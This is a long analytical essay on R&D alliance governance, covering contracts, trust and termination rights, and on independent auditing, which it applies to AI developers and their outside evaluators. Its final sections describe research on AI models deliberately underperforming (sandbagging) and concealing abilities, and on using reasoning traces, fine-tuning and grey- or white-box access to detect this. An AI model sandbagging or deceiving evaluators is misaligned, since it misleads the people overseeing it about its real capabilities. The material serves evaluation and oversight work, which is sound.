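Competition law could explain why rivals avoid joint ventures and prefer narrow alliances without joint marketing, even if they aren't worried about their secrets. Authorities tend to look harder at a company that two rivals own together than at a contract between them, and rivals that market their products jointly invite questions about prices.

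Oxley and Sampson think this is unlikely to be the main reason. They point out that US laws passed in 1984 and 1993 softened the treatment of joint research and production. They add that if legal risk were driving decisions, it should affect the choice between a contract and a joint venture more consistently than it affects the scope of the work, and they do not generally see this pattern.

Neither argument is decisive, so legal caution remains a plausible explanation for at least part of what they found. The laws, as they describe them, cover research and production, while the activity rivals avoided was marketing. And in several of their estimates, being in the same industry affects the choice of form more clearly than the scope.

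### Alliances with many partners

Groups of three or more telecommunications firms set up joint ventures more often than pairs did, as the theory predicts. But Sampson estimates that firms in these larger ventures had about 79% fewer patents than firms in two-partner ventures. When firms worked together under contracts instead, the number of partners made no significant difference to patenting.

She recognises that this contradicts the theory and suggests that larger groups may do better when each partner can make its own decisions. That makes sense, since consensus is harder to reach in a larger group. Joint ventures between firms from different countries also had about 60% fewer patents than domestic ones, while alliances governed by contract again showed no significant difference. These estimates come from the same few joint ventures as the rest, so their exact size is unreliable, but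 they are still evidence against her assumption that bureaucratic costs do not depend on the hazard.

Sampson's results also cast doubt on her measure of hazard. In her first model, she treats a large number of partners as a sign that an alliance needs a joint venture, because firms in such alliances tended to choose one. In her second model, joint ventures with many partners produced the least. The firms may have chosen wrongly, and if so, their choices are a bad guide to what an alliance needs.

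Research on other industries suggests that firms do not always respond to extra partners with heavier governance. *Choosing Between Safeguards* argues that monitoring becomes cumbersome in a large group, so firms do less together instead of sharing ownership, and its data on research alliances in various industries support this. Sala's student thesis at the University of Twente, *Governing explorative and exploitative Strategic Technology Alliances*, likewise found that pairs of firms relied on shared ownership more than larger groups did, the reverse of the pattern in telecommunications.

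Studies also disagree about competitors. *Choosing Between Safeguards* argues that direct rivals are more likely to share ownership, because shared ownership lets them monitor the exchange of knowledge carefully. Oxley and Sampson expected this too, but found that direct rivals were less likely to do so. Firms evidently deal with the same hazard in more than one way, and researchers cannot tell from the choice alone which way works better.

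### Is over-governance really the worse mistake?

Sampson's 2007 paper complicates her earlier conclusion that contracts are more efficient in all but the most extreme cases. This time she focused on how much the partners' technologies differed, which she measured by comparing the technical classes of their patents. Each alliance received a score between 0, for partners who worked in the same fields in the same proportions, and 1, for partners with no fields in common.

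Partners did best when they differed moderately. Her model predicted 398 weighted patents for a typical firm at a difference score of 0.62, compared with 27 for the most similar partners in the sample and 83 for partners with nothing in common. She argues that similar firms have little to teach each other and that very different firms struggle to understand each other's knowledge.

She also found that joint ventures brought larger benefits than contracts when the partners' technologies differed greatly. She argues that shared managers and permanent staff make it easier to pass on difficult knowledge, and that firms share more when they feel protected. In this account, the structure that she blamed for slowing research in her earlier paper can also make it possible.

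The two papers are hard to reconcile. Very different partners were common in her sample, where the median score was 1, the highest possible. If joint ventures help such partners, they should have been worth considering in a large share of the alliances, not just in extreme cases. Both papers use nearly the same alliances and patents, so the conflict probably comes from how she grouped the data and which features she emphasised.

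In a summary of the 2007 paper, the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2006) recommended reserving joint ventures for very diverse partners or ambitious projects. But in the 2004 results, ambitious projects were among those that produced fewer patents under joint ventures. The advice may still be right if such projects take longer than four years to produce results, but neither paper tests this.

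Evidence from another industry suggests that too little governance is slightly worse than too much, contrary to the earlier finding. *Governance of R&D alliances from a transaction cost based view* (Kaleveld, 2011), a student thesis at Utrecht University, examined Dutch alliances developing solar cells. Alliances with matched governance performed 56% better than mismatched ones, close to Sampson's 62%. Under-governance reduced innovative performance by 33.5%, and over-governance reduced it by 27%.

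The agreement on the overall figure is less impressive than it looks, because Sampson's 62% comes almost entirely from over-governance, while in the Dutch alliances over-governance and under-governance did similar harm. Kaleveld's percentages also do not quite fit together. If mismatched alliances lost 27% to 33.5%, matched ones should have done at most about 50% better, unless the groups also differed in other ways.

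Sampson's ranking of the two mistakes depends on a fraction of 65 joint ventures, and on patents that may have been unrelated to them. A student thesis about one industry in one small country would not normally count for much against a paper in a leading journal, but it is enough to leave a ranking with so little support open.

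## Do detailed contracts strengthen or weaken cooperation?

Sampson compared contracts with joint ventures, but contracts also differ greatly from one another. Two pairs of chipmakers, for example, each agreed to develop flash memory. ST Microelectronics and Benchmarq wrote down how many employees each would contribute, what the silicon wafers would cost and what each progress review would cover. AMD and Fujitsu promised to "fully cooperate" and specified few details. Ryall and Sampson (2002), in *Formal and Informal Governance in Technology Alliance Contracts*, noticed that AMD and Fujitsu had worked together many times before. Perhaps the two companies trusted each other enough not to need a detailed contract.

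In what economists call relational governance, trust, reputation and the prospect of future work keep partners cooperating without help from a court. If it can replace a detailed contract, partners who get on well can avoid much of the cost of heavy governance. But if trust depends on clear terms, a shorter contract could reduce both clarity and trust.

### Two views of contracts and trust

Many sociologists and psychologists think formal contracts damage relationships. A firm that demands penalties for cheating reveals that it expects cheating, and its partner may stop doing favours that nobody can enforce. Todd Zenger, a professor of organisation and strategy, describes this view in WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* but disagrees. He argues that the more two firms settle in writing, the less they have to take on trust, which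 makes it easier to trust each other about everything else.

Managers often tell researchers that the written contract hardly matters. Zenger thinks these managers may be describing an established relationship and forgetting how much the contract helped at the start.

Economic theory does not settle the disagreement. In *Do Prior Alliances Influence Alliance Contract Structure?*, Ryall and Sampson (2006) point out that working together has two opposite effects on the next contract. An extra clause brings less benefit because the partners already have reasons to behave well, but it also costs less to write because they know more about each other and what tends to go wrong. The contract will become shorter if the benefit falls faster than the cost, and longer if the cost falls faster.

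### What the tests found

In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, Poppo and Zenger (2002) surveyed managers whose companies bought information services. Companies with more customised contracts also had stronger relational governance, and having both was associated with better results.

Ryall and Sampson tested the same question on 52 contracts for joint technology development. They counted six kinds of detail: technical specifications, deadlines for each stage, the number of employees each firm would contribute, named staff, the technologies each firm would bring, and ownership of particular technologies. Firms that had worked together before wrote more detailed contracts, and so did firms with more experience of alliances in general. These results went against the explanation suggested by the AMD and Fujitsu contract.

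Contracts were less detailed only when the same two firms had another alliance running at the same time. Ryall and Sampson suggest that each firm could then punish bad behaviour in one project by retaliating in the other. Past alliances, by contrast, seem to teach partners what to write into their contracts.

The sample is small for such a fine distinction. Only 14 of the 52 contracts were between firms that had worked together before, and all came from filings by public companies, which mostly disclose their more important agreements. But the published version of the research, *Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms* (Ryall and Sampson, 2009), adds that firms that made deals often were also more likely to include penalties. This is hard to explain if contracts and trust are substitutes.

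*Contract's Role in Relational Contract* offers an explanation for why familiar partners would want formal penalties. The main informal punishment is to end the relationship, which also hurts the punishing firm, especially when the relationship is valuable. With a formal penalty, the partners can choose the amount and procedure in advance, so they can deter a small breach without threatening to end the relationship.

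Other studies support this conclusion. Reuer and Ariño surveyed Spanish firms for *Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances*. They expected firms that had worked together before to need less formal governance, but found that these firms were more likely to choose shared ownership. *Revisiting the Interplay between Contractual and Relational Governance* (Cao and Lumineau, 2015) combined 149 studies covering 33,051 relationships between organisations and found that, on average, stronger contracts went with more trust and stronger norms of cooperation.

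These studies make it unlikely that detailed contracts usually destroy trust, but they don't show that contracts create it, because partners who already trust each other may be more willing to spend months negotiating a long agreement.

### Control, coordination and adaptation

The clauses that make a contract detailed serve different purposes. Control clauses limit a partner's ability to cheat, for example by requiring secrecy (as AI developers do of evaluators) or allowing a lawsuit. Coordination clauses help willing partners work together by settling who does what, when, and how they report progress. Adaptation clauses settle how the partners will deal with change. For example, two biotechnology companies, Sunesis and Biogen Idec, agreed in advance how to share the cost of licences they might later need from other firms.

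Control clauses are the most likely to harm trust, because they concern what a partner might do wrong. They can also make good behaviour less informative. If a partner keeps a secret under threat of a lawsuit, the other side learns little about whether that partner would have kept it without the threat.

Including a timetable does not imply distrust, and leaving it out can cause suspicion. Two honest firms that understand a deadline differently may each conclude that the other is not doing its share. Ryall and Sampson note that a contract can be useful as a plan even if neither side intends to enforce it. Most of the details they counted are planning details, so their finding about detail is mainly evidence for coordination clauses. Their finding about penalties is better evidence that control clauses can coexist with a good relationship.

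Coordination and control clauses overlap in practice. *The Effects of Contract Detail and Prior Ties on Contract Change* (Xing, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) follows earlier work in treating the right to audit a partner's records as a coordination clause, but a firm that has to open its books to outside accountants may well see it as control.

### The right to end a project

Some research is too open-ended for either a detailed plan or a list of forbidden acts. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2010) studies this problem in biotechnology, where large pharmaceutical companies often pay smaller firms to do research. The smaller firm usually has several projects and may spend the money on a different one, or on work that mainly interests academics. ALZA, a drug delivery company, and the pharmaceutical company Ciba-Geigy signed a research agreement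 in 1978 and dissolved it at the end of 1981, after tensions over ALZA's work with third parties and its scientists' publications.

If the partners already have a particular drug candidate, they can list the experiments to perform. If they don't, the financing firm may notice that the researchers have drifted away from the project but be unable to prove it in court. Lerner and Malmendier's solution is to let the financing firm end the project without giving a reason. Ending the project gives the firm broad rights to the research, including discoveries outside the original project, but also costs it money.

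Some invented numbers illustrate this. If the researchers focus on the project, it is worth 100 to the financing firm, and their side discoveries are worth 20 to the research firm. If they divert their effort, the project is worth only 40, but the side discoveries are worth 50. If the financing firm had no right to end the project, the researchers would divert their effort and earn 50 instead of 20.

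If the financing firm has that right, ending the project costs it 5% of the project's value, because it has to find new researchers. It takes over the side discoveries but can earn only 30% of what they were worth to the research firm. It also has to pay the research firm 5.

| | Researchers focus | Researchers divert effort |
|---|---|---|
| Financing firm continues | 100 | 40 |
| Financing firm ends the project | 95 + 6 − 5 = 96 | 38 + 15 − 5 = 48 |
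| Financing firm's better choice | Continue | End the project |
| Research firm then receives | 20 | 5 |

The researchers can work out that diverting effort would leave them with 5, so they focus on the project and keep 20, and the financing firm never has to use its right.

The payment of 5 protects the researchers. Without it, the financing firm would get 101 by ending a well-run project and seizing their discoveries, but only 100 by continuing. If the payment were above 13, however, ending even a diverted project would cost the firm too much, so the threat of termination would not deter the researchers from diverting it.

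The threat is also weak if the researchers are hard to replace. Suppose ending the project halved its value. Even with no payment to the researchers, ending a diverted project would bring the financing firm 20 + 15 = 35, less than the 40 from continuing. The financing firm could make the threat believable by promising the researchers 6 if the project continues, which would cut its return from continuing to 34. But it would also have to pay the 6 to researchers who behaved well. A research firm with enough cash could solve the problem more cheaply by promising to pay the financing firm 6 if the project ended.

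Lerner and Malmendier reach the same general conclusion. When the research firm is short of cash, the financing firm earns less from this arrangement than from a contract that specifies the work, so it should use the arrangement only when it can't specify the work. When the research firm has plenty of cash, the arrangement costs no more than a contract that specifies the work, and the theory doesn't predict which one the firms will choose.

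Lerner and Malmendier tested this on 580 biotechnology agreements. As predicted, termination rights combined with broad property rights were more common when the partners had no specific drug candidate. The relationship was strongest among the research firms with the least money and statistically insignificant among those with the most, though the difference between the two groups was too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. They also considered whether financing firms wanted broad rights because they had contributed expertise as well as money. When they excluded the firms that might have done so, the result was, if anything, stronger.

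This is good evidence that companies write contracts as the theory predicts, but weaker evidence that the contracts work, because Lerner and Malmendier did not measure whether researchers diverted less effort. The model also assumes that the financing firm can tell when researchers are diverting effort, which is difficult if the firm doesn't understand the work.

### Steering committees

Partners can also leave decisions open and appoint a joint steering committee to make them as the research proceeds. This arrangement falls between a pooling contract and a joint venture, because the partners make some decisions together without creating a company. *Planning for Risk or Planning for Performance?* (Furlotti, 2007) reports that most such committees in biotechnology require unanimous consent. They therefore risk the same deadlock as the board of a joint venture.

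Endocon and Apollo Genetics' 1996 agreement to develop a hormone implant for Alzheimer's disease was only 20 pages long and listed no specific research tasks. A committee with equal numbers from each company made the decisions, and neither company had the final say on anything. If the committee deadlocked, the dispute went to senior executives. Either company could leave with 60 days' notice, but it would lose all its rights to the product. This gave each company a strong reason to stay and settle disagreements, so the short contract did not rely on goodwill alone.

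Sunesis and Biogen Idec made the opposite choice in 2004, signing an agreement to develop cancer drugs that ran to about 204 pages and included a schedule of 59 activities. They also had a committee, but Biogen could cast the deciding vote if the members disagreed. A deciding vote prevents deadlock, but this one left Sunesis without a veto over work that mainly benefited Biogen. Furlotti used these cases to show how varied contracts can be and did not compare their results, so we can't tell from them which kind of committee works better.

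### When partners rewrite the contract

Partners can correct a bad contract if they are willing to reopen it. Reuer and Ariño found that Spanish firms had renegotiated about a fifth of their alliances. Firms were more likely to renegotiate when the original governance did not fit the alliance's risks, which suggests that some firms notice and try to fix their mistakes.

*Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances* also estimates the effects of the two kinds of mistake separately. Over-governance clearly made renegotiation more likely, while the estimate for under-governance was smaller and not statistically significant. These results do not establish that firms find over-governance more troublesome, because the difference between the two estimates was not significant either and the analysis covered only 71 alliances, of which about 14 had changed their contracts.

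Firms also renegotiated more often when they had made investments that they could not easily use elsewhere. They may have had more reason to repair the alliance, or their partners may have used the investment to demand better terms. Reuer and Ariño (2003), in *Alliance Dynamics for Entrepreneurial Firms*, used the same survey and found that small firms were less likely than large firms to correct mismatched governance and more likely to make such investments without contractual protection. The freedom to renegotiate is therefore worth less to a partner with little bargaining power.

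Contracts changed much more often in the 115 joint ventures in China that Xing and colleagues surveyed than in the Spanish alliances. Partners had altered at least one of eight standard clauses in 87% of the Chinese ventures. The researchers suggest this may be because China's economy was changing quickly. The Chinese ventures were also older, averaging about 13 years compared with about four for the Spanish alliances, and the survey asked about each clause separately, which probably revealed smaller changes.

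Partners in China strengthened or added contract clauses more often than they weakened or removed them. More detailed contracts changed slightly less, with about 4% fewer altered clauses for each extra point on a five-point scale of detail. Each earlier collaboration between the partners was associated with about 3% more altered clauses.

Xing and colleagues found that for each earlier collaboration, partners added or strengthened about 7% more enforcement clauses, such as those on secrecy and lawsuits. Earlier collaborations were not significantly associated with changes to coordination clauses. If enforcement clauses usually offended people, familiar partners should have been the most reluctant to add them. They may instead have known each other well enough to raise an awkward subject without causing offence.

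### After a disruption

Trust often depends on particular people, who can leave or lose their authority. Xing and colleagues note that putting changes in writing helps an alliance cope when staff leave, because their replacements can read what the partners agreed.

Keller, Lumineau and colleagues (2021), in *Alliance Governance Mechanisms in the Face of Disruption*, studied an alliance between a large pharmaceutical company and a small biotechnology firm. The two had been developing a veterinary drug for several months when the larger company reorganised. The relationship came under severe strain, and the partners eventually had to adjust how they worked together.

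Earlier research had suggested that contracts and trust both become steadily more useful as a relationship continues. In this alliance, the benefits and drawbacks of each changed after the disruption and again after the adjustment. Keller and colleagues also found that the usual division between written contracts and unwritten trust was too simple to explain what happened. They distinguish four kinds of governance:

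| | Enforceable in court | Kept up by the partners themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Written down | Termination and audit rights | Meeting procedures, rules for decisions, staff exchanges |
| Not written down | Some understandings about secrecy or who does which task | Trust and good personal relationships |

People debating contracts and trust can easily overlook written procedures that no court will enforce. Partners can set up regular meetings or exchange staff without threatening each other, and new managers can continue these arrangements after the people who set them up leave. The example of a single alliance can't establish how often this helps, but it gives partners a reason to write down more than their legal obligations.

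## What changes when one partner has to judge the other?

The chipmakers and drug companies in these alliances argued about effort, secrecy and money, but they all wanted the research to succeed. An AI developer and its evaluator may not want the same thing. When a developer lets METR check its claim that a model is safe, it benefits if METR confirms the claim, but a finding against it may delay a release or embarrass the company.

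When one partner has to judge the other, the work is an audit. The examiner acts on behalf of people who cannot look for themselves, and the company being examined may prefer a particular finding. Leaks and low effort are still risks, but the examiner may also slant the finding to please the company, or the company may withhold it from the people who need it.

### From alliance to audit

Joint safety research includes both alliances and audits, with a good deal in between:

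| Work | What the developer hopes for | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research | A method that works, which the partner wants too | Closest to an alliance |
| Red-teaming | A private list of weaknesses to fix | Mostly alliance |
| Testing before release | Early warning of dangers, but also a launch on schedule | In between |
| Investigating an incident | The cause, with as little blame as possible | Mostly audit |
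| Reviewing a risk report | Agreement with a conclusion it has already reached | Closest to an audit |

These positions are rough and depend on who will read the result. A red team that reports only to the developer's engineers is helping them. If the developer plans to cite the same exercise as proof that its safeguards are strong, it has a reason to hope the red team finds little.

### The public does not sign the contract

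Only the company and its auditor sign an audit contract. The customers, governments and members of the public who rely on the report usually can't see the terms, enforce them or replace the auditor. Partners in an alliance who agree on bad terms lose patents or money themselves, so they have some reason to negotiate better terms next time. When bad audit terms lead to a flattering report, the company benefits and the auditor is still paid, so they have much less reason to improve the terms because most of the loss falls on other people.

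The threshold model can also include the public's losses. In the earlier example, heavy governance cost an extra 30 and saved the partners 4 per unit of hazard, so it was worthwhile for them when the hazard exceeded 30/4 = 7.5. Suppose it also saves the public 2 per unit. Counting everyone's losses, the threshold falls to 30/(4 + 2) = 5. If the hazard is between 5 and 7.5, the partners will choose light terms because those are better for them, even though heavy governance would be better once the public's losses are counted.

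Many heavier controls protect the company rather than the public, contrary to the example's assumption. For instance, a clause that lets the company approve every sentence of a report is a heavy control, but it makes the report less useful to everyone else. In an audit, the amount of governance therefore matters less than whom each control protects.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to protect an audit comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the state's more polluting plants have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

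In the audit system studied in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The paper reports that plants paid about $480 for an audit on average. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers put 233 randomly chosen plants under a reformed system for two years and left another 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

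- Random assignment: a lottery gave each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Central payment: auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a pool of money raised for the study, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Repeat checks: staff from independent engineering colleges arrived unannounced and took 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days after the auditor.
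- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only: the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the usual system. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the repeat checks put 59% over it. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking too clean to be true:

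| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some misreporting continued, since auditors in the reformed system still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the repeat checks found.

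The reform changed how individual audit firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors. Some firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found them 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed one.

Plants responded to more truthful audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue that the extreme readings are real because those plants had records of earlier violations.

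The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were also the most likely to be penalised. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. More accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

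### Which parts of the reform mattered?

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package because they had too few plants to test each part alone. Their experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the lottery, the central payment or the repeat checks.

The effect of accuracy pay is easier to isolate because it began a year later. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reformed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar jump at the other plants. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, since something else could have changed at the start of the year. Checks may also work by themselves, since auditors under the usual system reported more accurately after a surprise check at one of their plants.

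The researchers doubt that most of the parts would have much effect alone. Without checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Checks are weak if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

A tentative estimate puts the package's cost at $1,300 per plant, including new pollution equipment, and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. The researchers call these numbers far from definitive.

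### Publication clauses in drug trials

Gujarat's auditors sent their findings to the regulator, but many scientists who test drugs need a company's permission to publish theirs. Drug companies often pay university researchers to run trials of their products and hope for favourable results, while doctors and patients rely on what is published. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* describes how Boots Pharmaceutical tried to block a University of California study which found that the company's thyroid drug, Synthroid, worked no better than generic versions.

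University contracts with industry sponsors have offered researchers little protection. Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence* describes a survey of 108 medical schools, completed in January 2002. At the median school, only 1% of contracts gave report authors access to all the data from a multi-site trial, and fewer than 1% guaranteed publication.

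University administrators say they would refuse the most restrictive terms. Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed 107 institutions, and *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* (2005) reports that more than 85% would not let a sponsor revise a paper or decide whether to publish it. They were more divided about subtler influence. Half would let the sponsor draft the paper, and 24% would let it insert its own statistical analyses. Mello's team warned that sponsors could take their trials to the more permissive institutions, although it found few outward signs that would help a sponsor identify those institutions.

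Trial protocols, the plans that researchers submit to ethics committees, give a better idea of how much control sponsors obtain over publication. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined 647 protocols approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to review or block papers. The researchers counted these rights together because the wording was often ambiguous. However, a right to review only lets a company catch errors and protect secrets, while a right to block also lets it suppress a bad result.

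Other studies separate the two powers better:

- Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, found that the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the paper in 22 of 44 protocols from 1994–95. Another 18 contained other constraints.
- Williams, Tse and Zarin (2009), in *Characterizing Sponsor-Imposed Restrictions on Disclosing Results of Clinical Trials*, looked at 513 studies on a US register whose lead researchers did not work for the sponsor. Sponsors restricted disclosure in 415 (81%). In 78 (15%), the researcher could not disclose the results at all or needed the sponsor's approval.
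- Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, examined 42 trials approved in Denmark in 2012–13. Sponsors could delay publication in 21 (50%), and researchers had to accept the sponsor's comments in 13 (31%). Among the 32 trials that companies sponsored fully, 29 limited publication in some way.

Some restrictions have a good scientific reason. In 153 of the US studies, researchers at one site had to wait for the combined results from all sites, and a single site rarely has enough patients to give a reliable answer. But strict clauses are still in use. *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham*, a protocol published in June 2026 for a trial of a back pain treatment, forbids anyone to publish results without the sponsor's written consent.

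These figures measure what sponsors could do, and there is less evidence about how often they do it. In the Swiss, German and Canadian sample, journals published 60% of company-sponsored trials and 60% of researcher-sponsored trials that had some help from companies. These equal rates give no sign that company sponsors blocked more papers, but they don't show whether sponsors changed what the papers said. In an older survey of more than 2,000 life scientists, 20% had delayed publication by over six months, and 28% of those, or about 6% of everyone surveyed, had done so to slow the spread of unwelcome results. That 6% includes scientists who held back results without pressure from a sponsor.

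Readers can rarely tell when a sponsor had such a power. Kasenda and colleagues compared 268 protocols with the journal articles that followed, and 197 of the articles (74%) did not mention the publication agreement. Another 25 articles suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of them contained restrictions. None of the consent forms given to patients in the Danish trials mentioned limits on publication, though people often volunteer because they want to contribute to science.

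US law has required sponsors to disclose these agreements since 2008. The international guideline *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks researchers to state in the protocol what authority a sponsor has over reporting. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a published paper, but it doesn't give them access to papers that a sponsor has blocked.

### Four levers

The pollution audits and drug trials suggest four ways to make an examiner more independent: change who chooses it, who pays it, who checks its work or who controls its report.

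Who chooses the examiner probably matters more than who pays. When Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, it required plants to pay a fixed fee for their audits, but software picked the auditor. A plant that can't choose its auditor or change the fee has little to bargain with. An examiner whom the company chooses but doesn't pay remains under more pressure. METR takes no fees from AI developers, yet its wish to stay on good terms with them still affected its Hugging Face report. The Gujarat experiment can't confirm this ranking because it changed both choice and payment. AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, and some also pay them.

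A check on the examiner is useful only if the person doing it can repeat the examiner's work and has nothing to gain from the result. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, and the rules barred them from auditing those plants. Duflo and colleagues still warn that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

A partner that controls the report can also prevent one from being filed. Gujarat's auditors filled in a standard form and sent it to both the plant and the regulator, so a plant could not easily change the findings unnoticed. But roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and under the usual system the dirtiest plants seem to have been among them.

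*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standards for outside audits of AI developers. Its safeguards against conflicts of interest focus on money and personal ties. It recommends public registers of conflicts, waiting periods before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits, limits on selling that company other services, and disclosure of financial ties. These measures seem worthwhile, especially since many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies. But a company could comply with all of them and still pick the most lenient auditor, as plants in Gujarat could despite the limits on how long they could keep the same one.

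### Would an assigned examiner learn less?

Independence can make an examiner less effective. An auditor assigned by lottery has to learn how the company works and where to look, which an auditor who has returned for years already knows. *Audit Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Singer and Zhang, 2018) describes this learning as the main argument for letting financial auditors keep the same clients. A company may also share more information with a partner it chose.

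Research on financial audits gives mixed support to this view. *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* found that errors in company accounts took longer to come to light when the auditor had served longer, mainly over the first ten years. It also found that errors came to light faster at clients of Arthur Andersen, which had to change auditors when that firm collapsed in 2002, than at similar companies that kept their auditors. This comparison is better than most because the collapse forced the change, but the new auditors had unusual reason to distrust the old accounts.

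University of Kentucky's *have you kept your auditor too long* describes research that found public companies' audits improved as the relationship lengthened. For private companies, audit quality fell when the relationship became long and when the auditor earned more from other services. *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* offers one reason findings disagree, which is that companies and auditors that stay together differ from the start from those that part. It followed the same pairs over time and found no evidence that quality changed in either direction.

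This evidence is about how long an examiner should stay and doesn't settle who should choose the examiner. A company might tell an assigned auditor less than one it chose, which would be a bigger problem at an AI developer than at a factory. A pollution auditor can take a sample from a chimney, but an AI evaluator depends on employees to explain what happened and hand over the records. The Hugging Face investigators received fuller transcripts only after they noticed gaps.

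Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an examiner has a lot to learn, as when a financial auditor must learn a client's books. In AI, someone other than the developer could appoint an evaluator for several years, so that the evaluator would have time to learn and the developer could not dismiss it over a bad report. The developer's employees might still tell the evaluator only what they had to, so its contract would also need to guarantee access to records and interviews.

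## What access do outside partners get, and how is it protected?

Most outside evaluators see no more of a model than a paying customer does. Only a few had early or privileged access as of December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Developers have a reason to limit access because a partner that sees more can also leak more, a problem research alliances face too. But an evaluator with little access has to trust the developer about the rest.

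### What technical access reveals

Engineers call a device a black box when they can see what goes in and what comes out but not how it works. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access to a model into three levels:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Misuse of a version without safeguards |
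| Grey-box | Also retrain the model on chosen data and see some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Leaks of safeguard weaknesses, and clues to the model's size and design |
| White-box | Also inspect and change all of the model's internal activity | Someone reconstructs parts of the model |

Black-box access can mean access to the released product or to a version with fewer safeguards. An evaluator who has only the released product often can't tell whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because a safeguard stopped it. The developer can remove much of this doubt by supplying a version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests and switching off the filters on requests and answers. Tests of that version give a better idea of what a criminal could get from the model if the safeguards failed.

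A developer may also let the evaluator read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This helps the evaluator tell whether the model can't do a task or is refusing or deliberately underperforming, and notice reasoning about deception. The reasoning is useful evidence only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. METR (2026) treats a key that unlocks hidden reasoning as at least as sensitive as a key to an unreleased model.

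An evaluator who can only ask questions may miss rare behaviour, even with the best version of the model. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access to the model's probabilities, the evaluator could calculate the chance of that answer directly.

Retraining or fine-tuning a model can reveal abilities it conceals. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* with a game between two teams. One team trained five models, some of which performed below their real ability under certain conditions, and the other team had to identify which ones. The second team's black-box methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training consistently brought out the models' full performance and needed only a single correct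 demonstration of the task.

This is good evidence that conversation alone is not enough, though a model that learned on its own to hide its abilities might hide them differently from models that researchers trained for a game.

White-box access lets evaluators look for patterns inside the model that accompany lying, for example, or alter its internal activity to bring out behaviour that no request had triggered. The developer can provide this access without handing over a copy of the model. It can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators run approved tools through an interface, or invite them to its offices.

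Secure computing environments may eventually protect both sides by preventing the evaluator from taking the model and the developer from watching the tests and then training its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software from the nonprofit OpenMined for this purpose, but *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that they used it only on small systems not in commercial use.

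### Documents and interviews

Even a perfect test of one model can give a false impression of the company. A developer may have research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An evaluator who tests only the best-known model may never learn that a riskier one exists.

Documents can fill some of these gaps. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of useful information: the training data, how the developer sets up the model for use, its internal test results and its safety measures. For instance, the share of training data with both peaceful and harmful uses suggests which dangerous abilities to test for. Full records of internal tests can show whether the developer tried hard enough to find an ability before reporting that the model lacked it.

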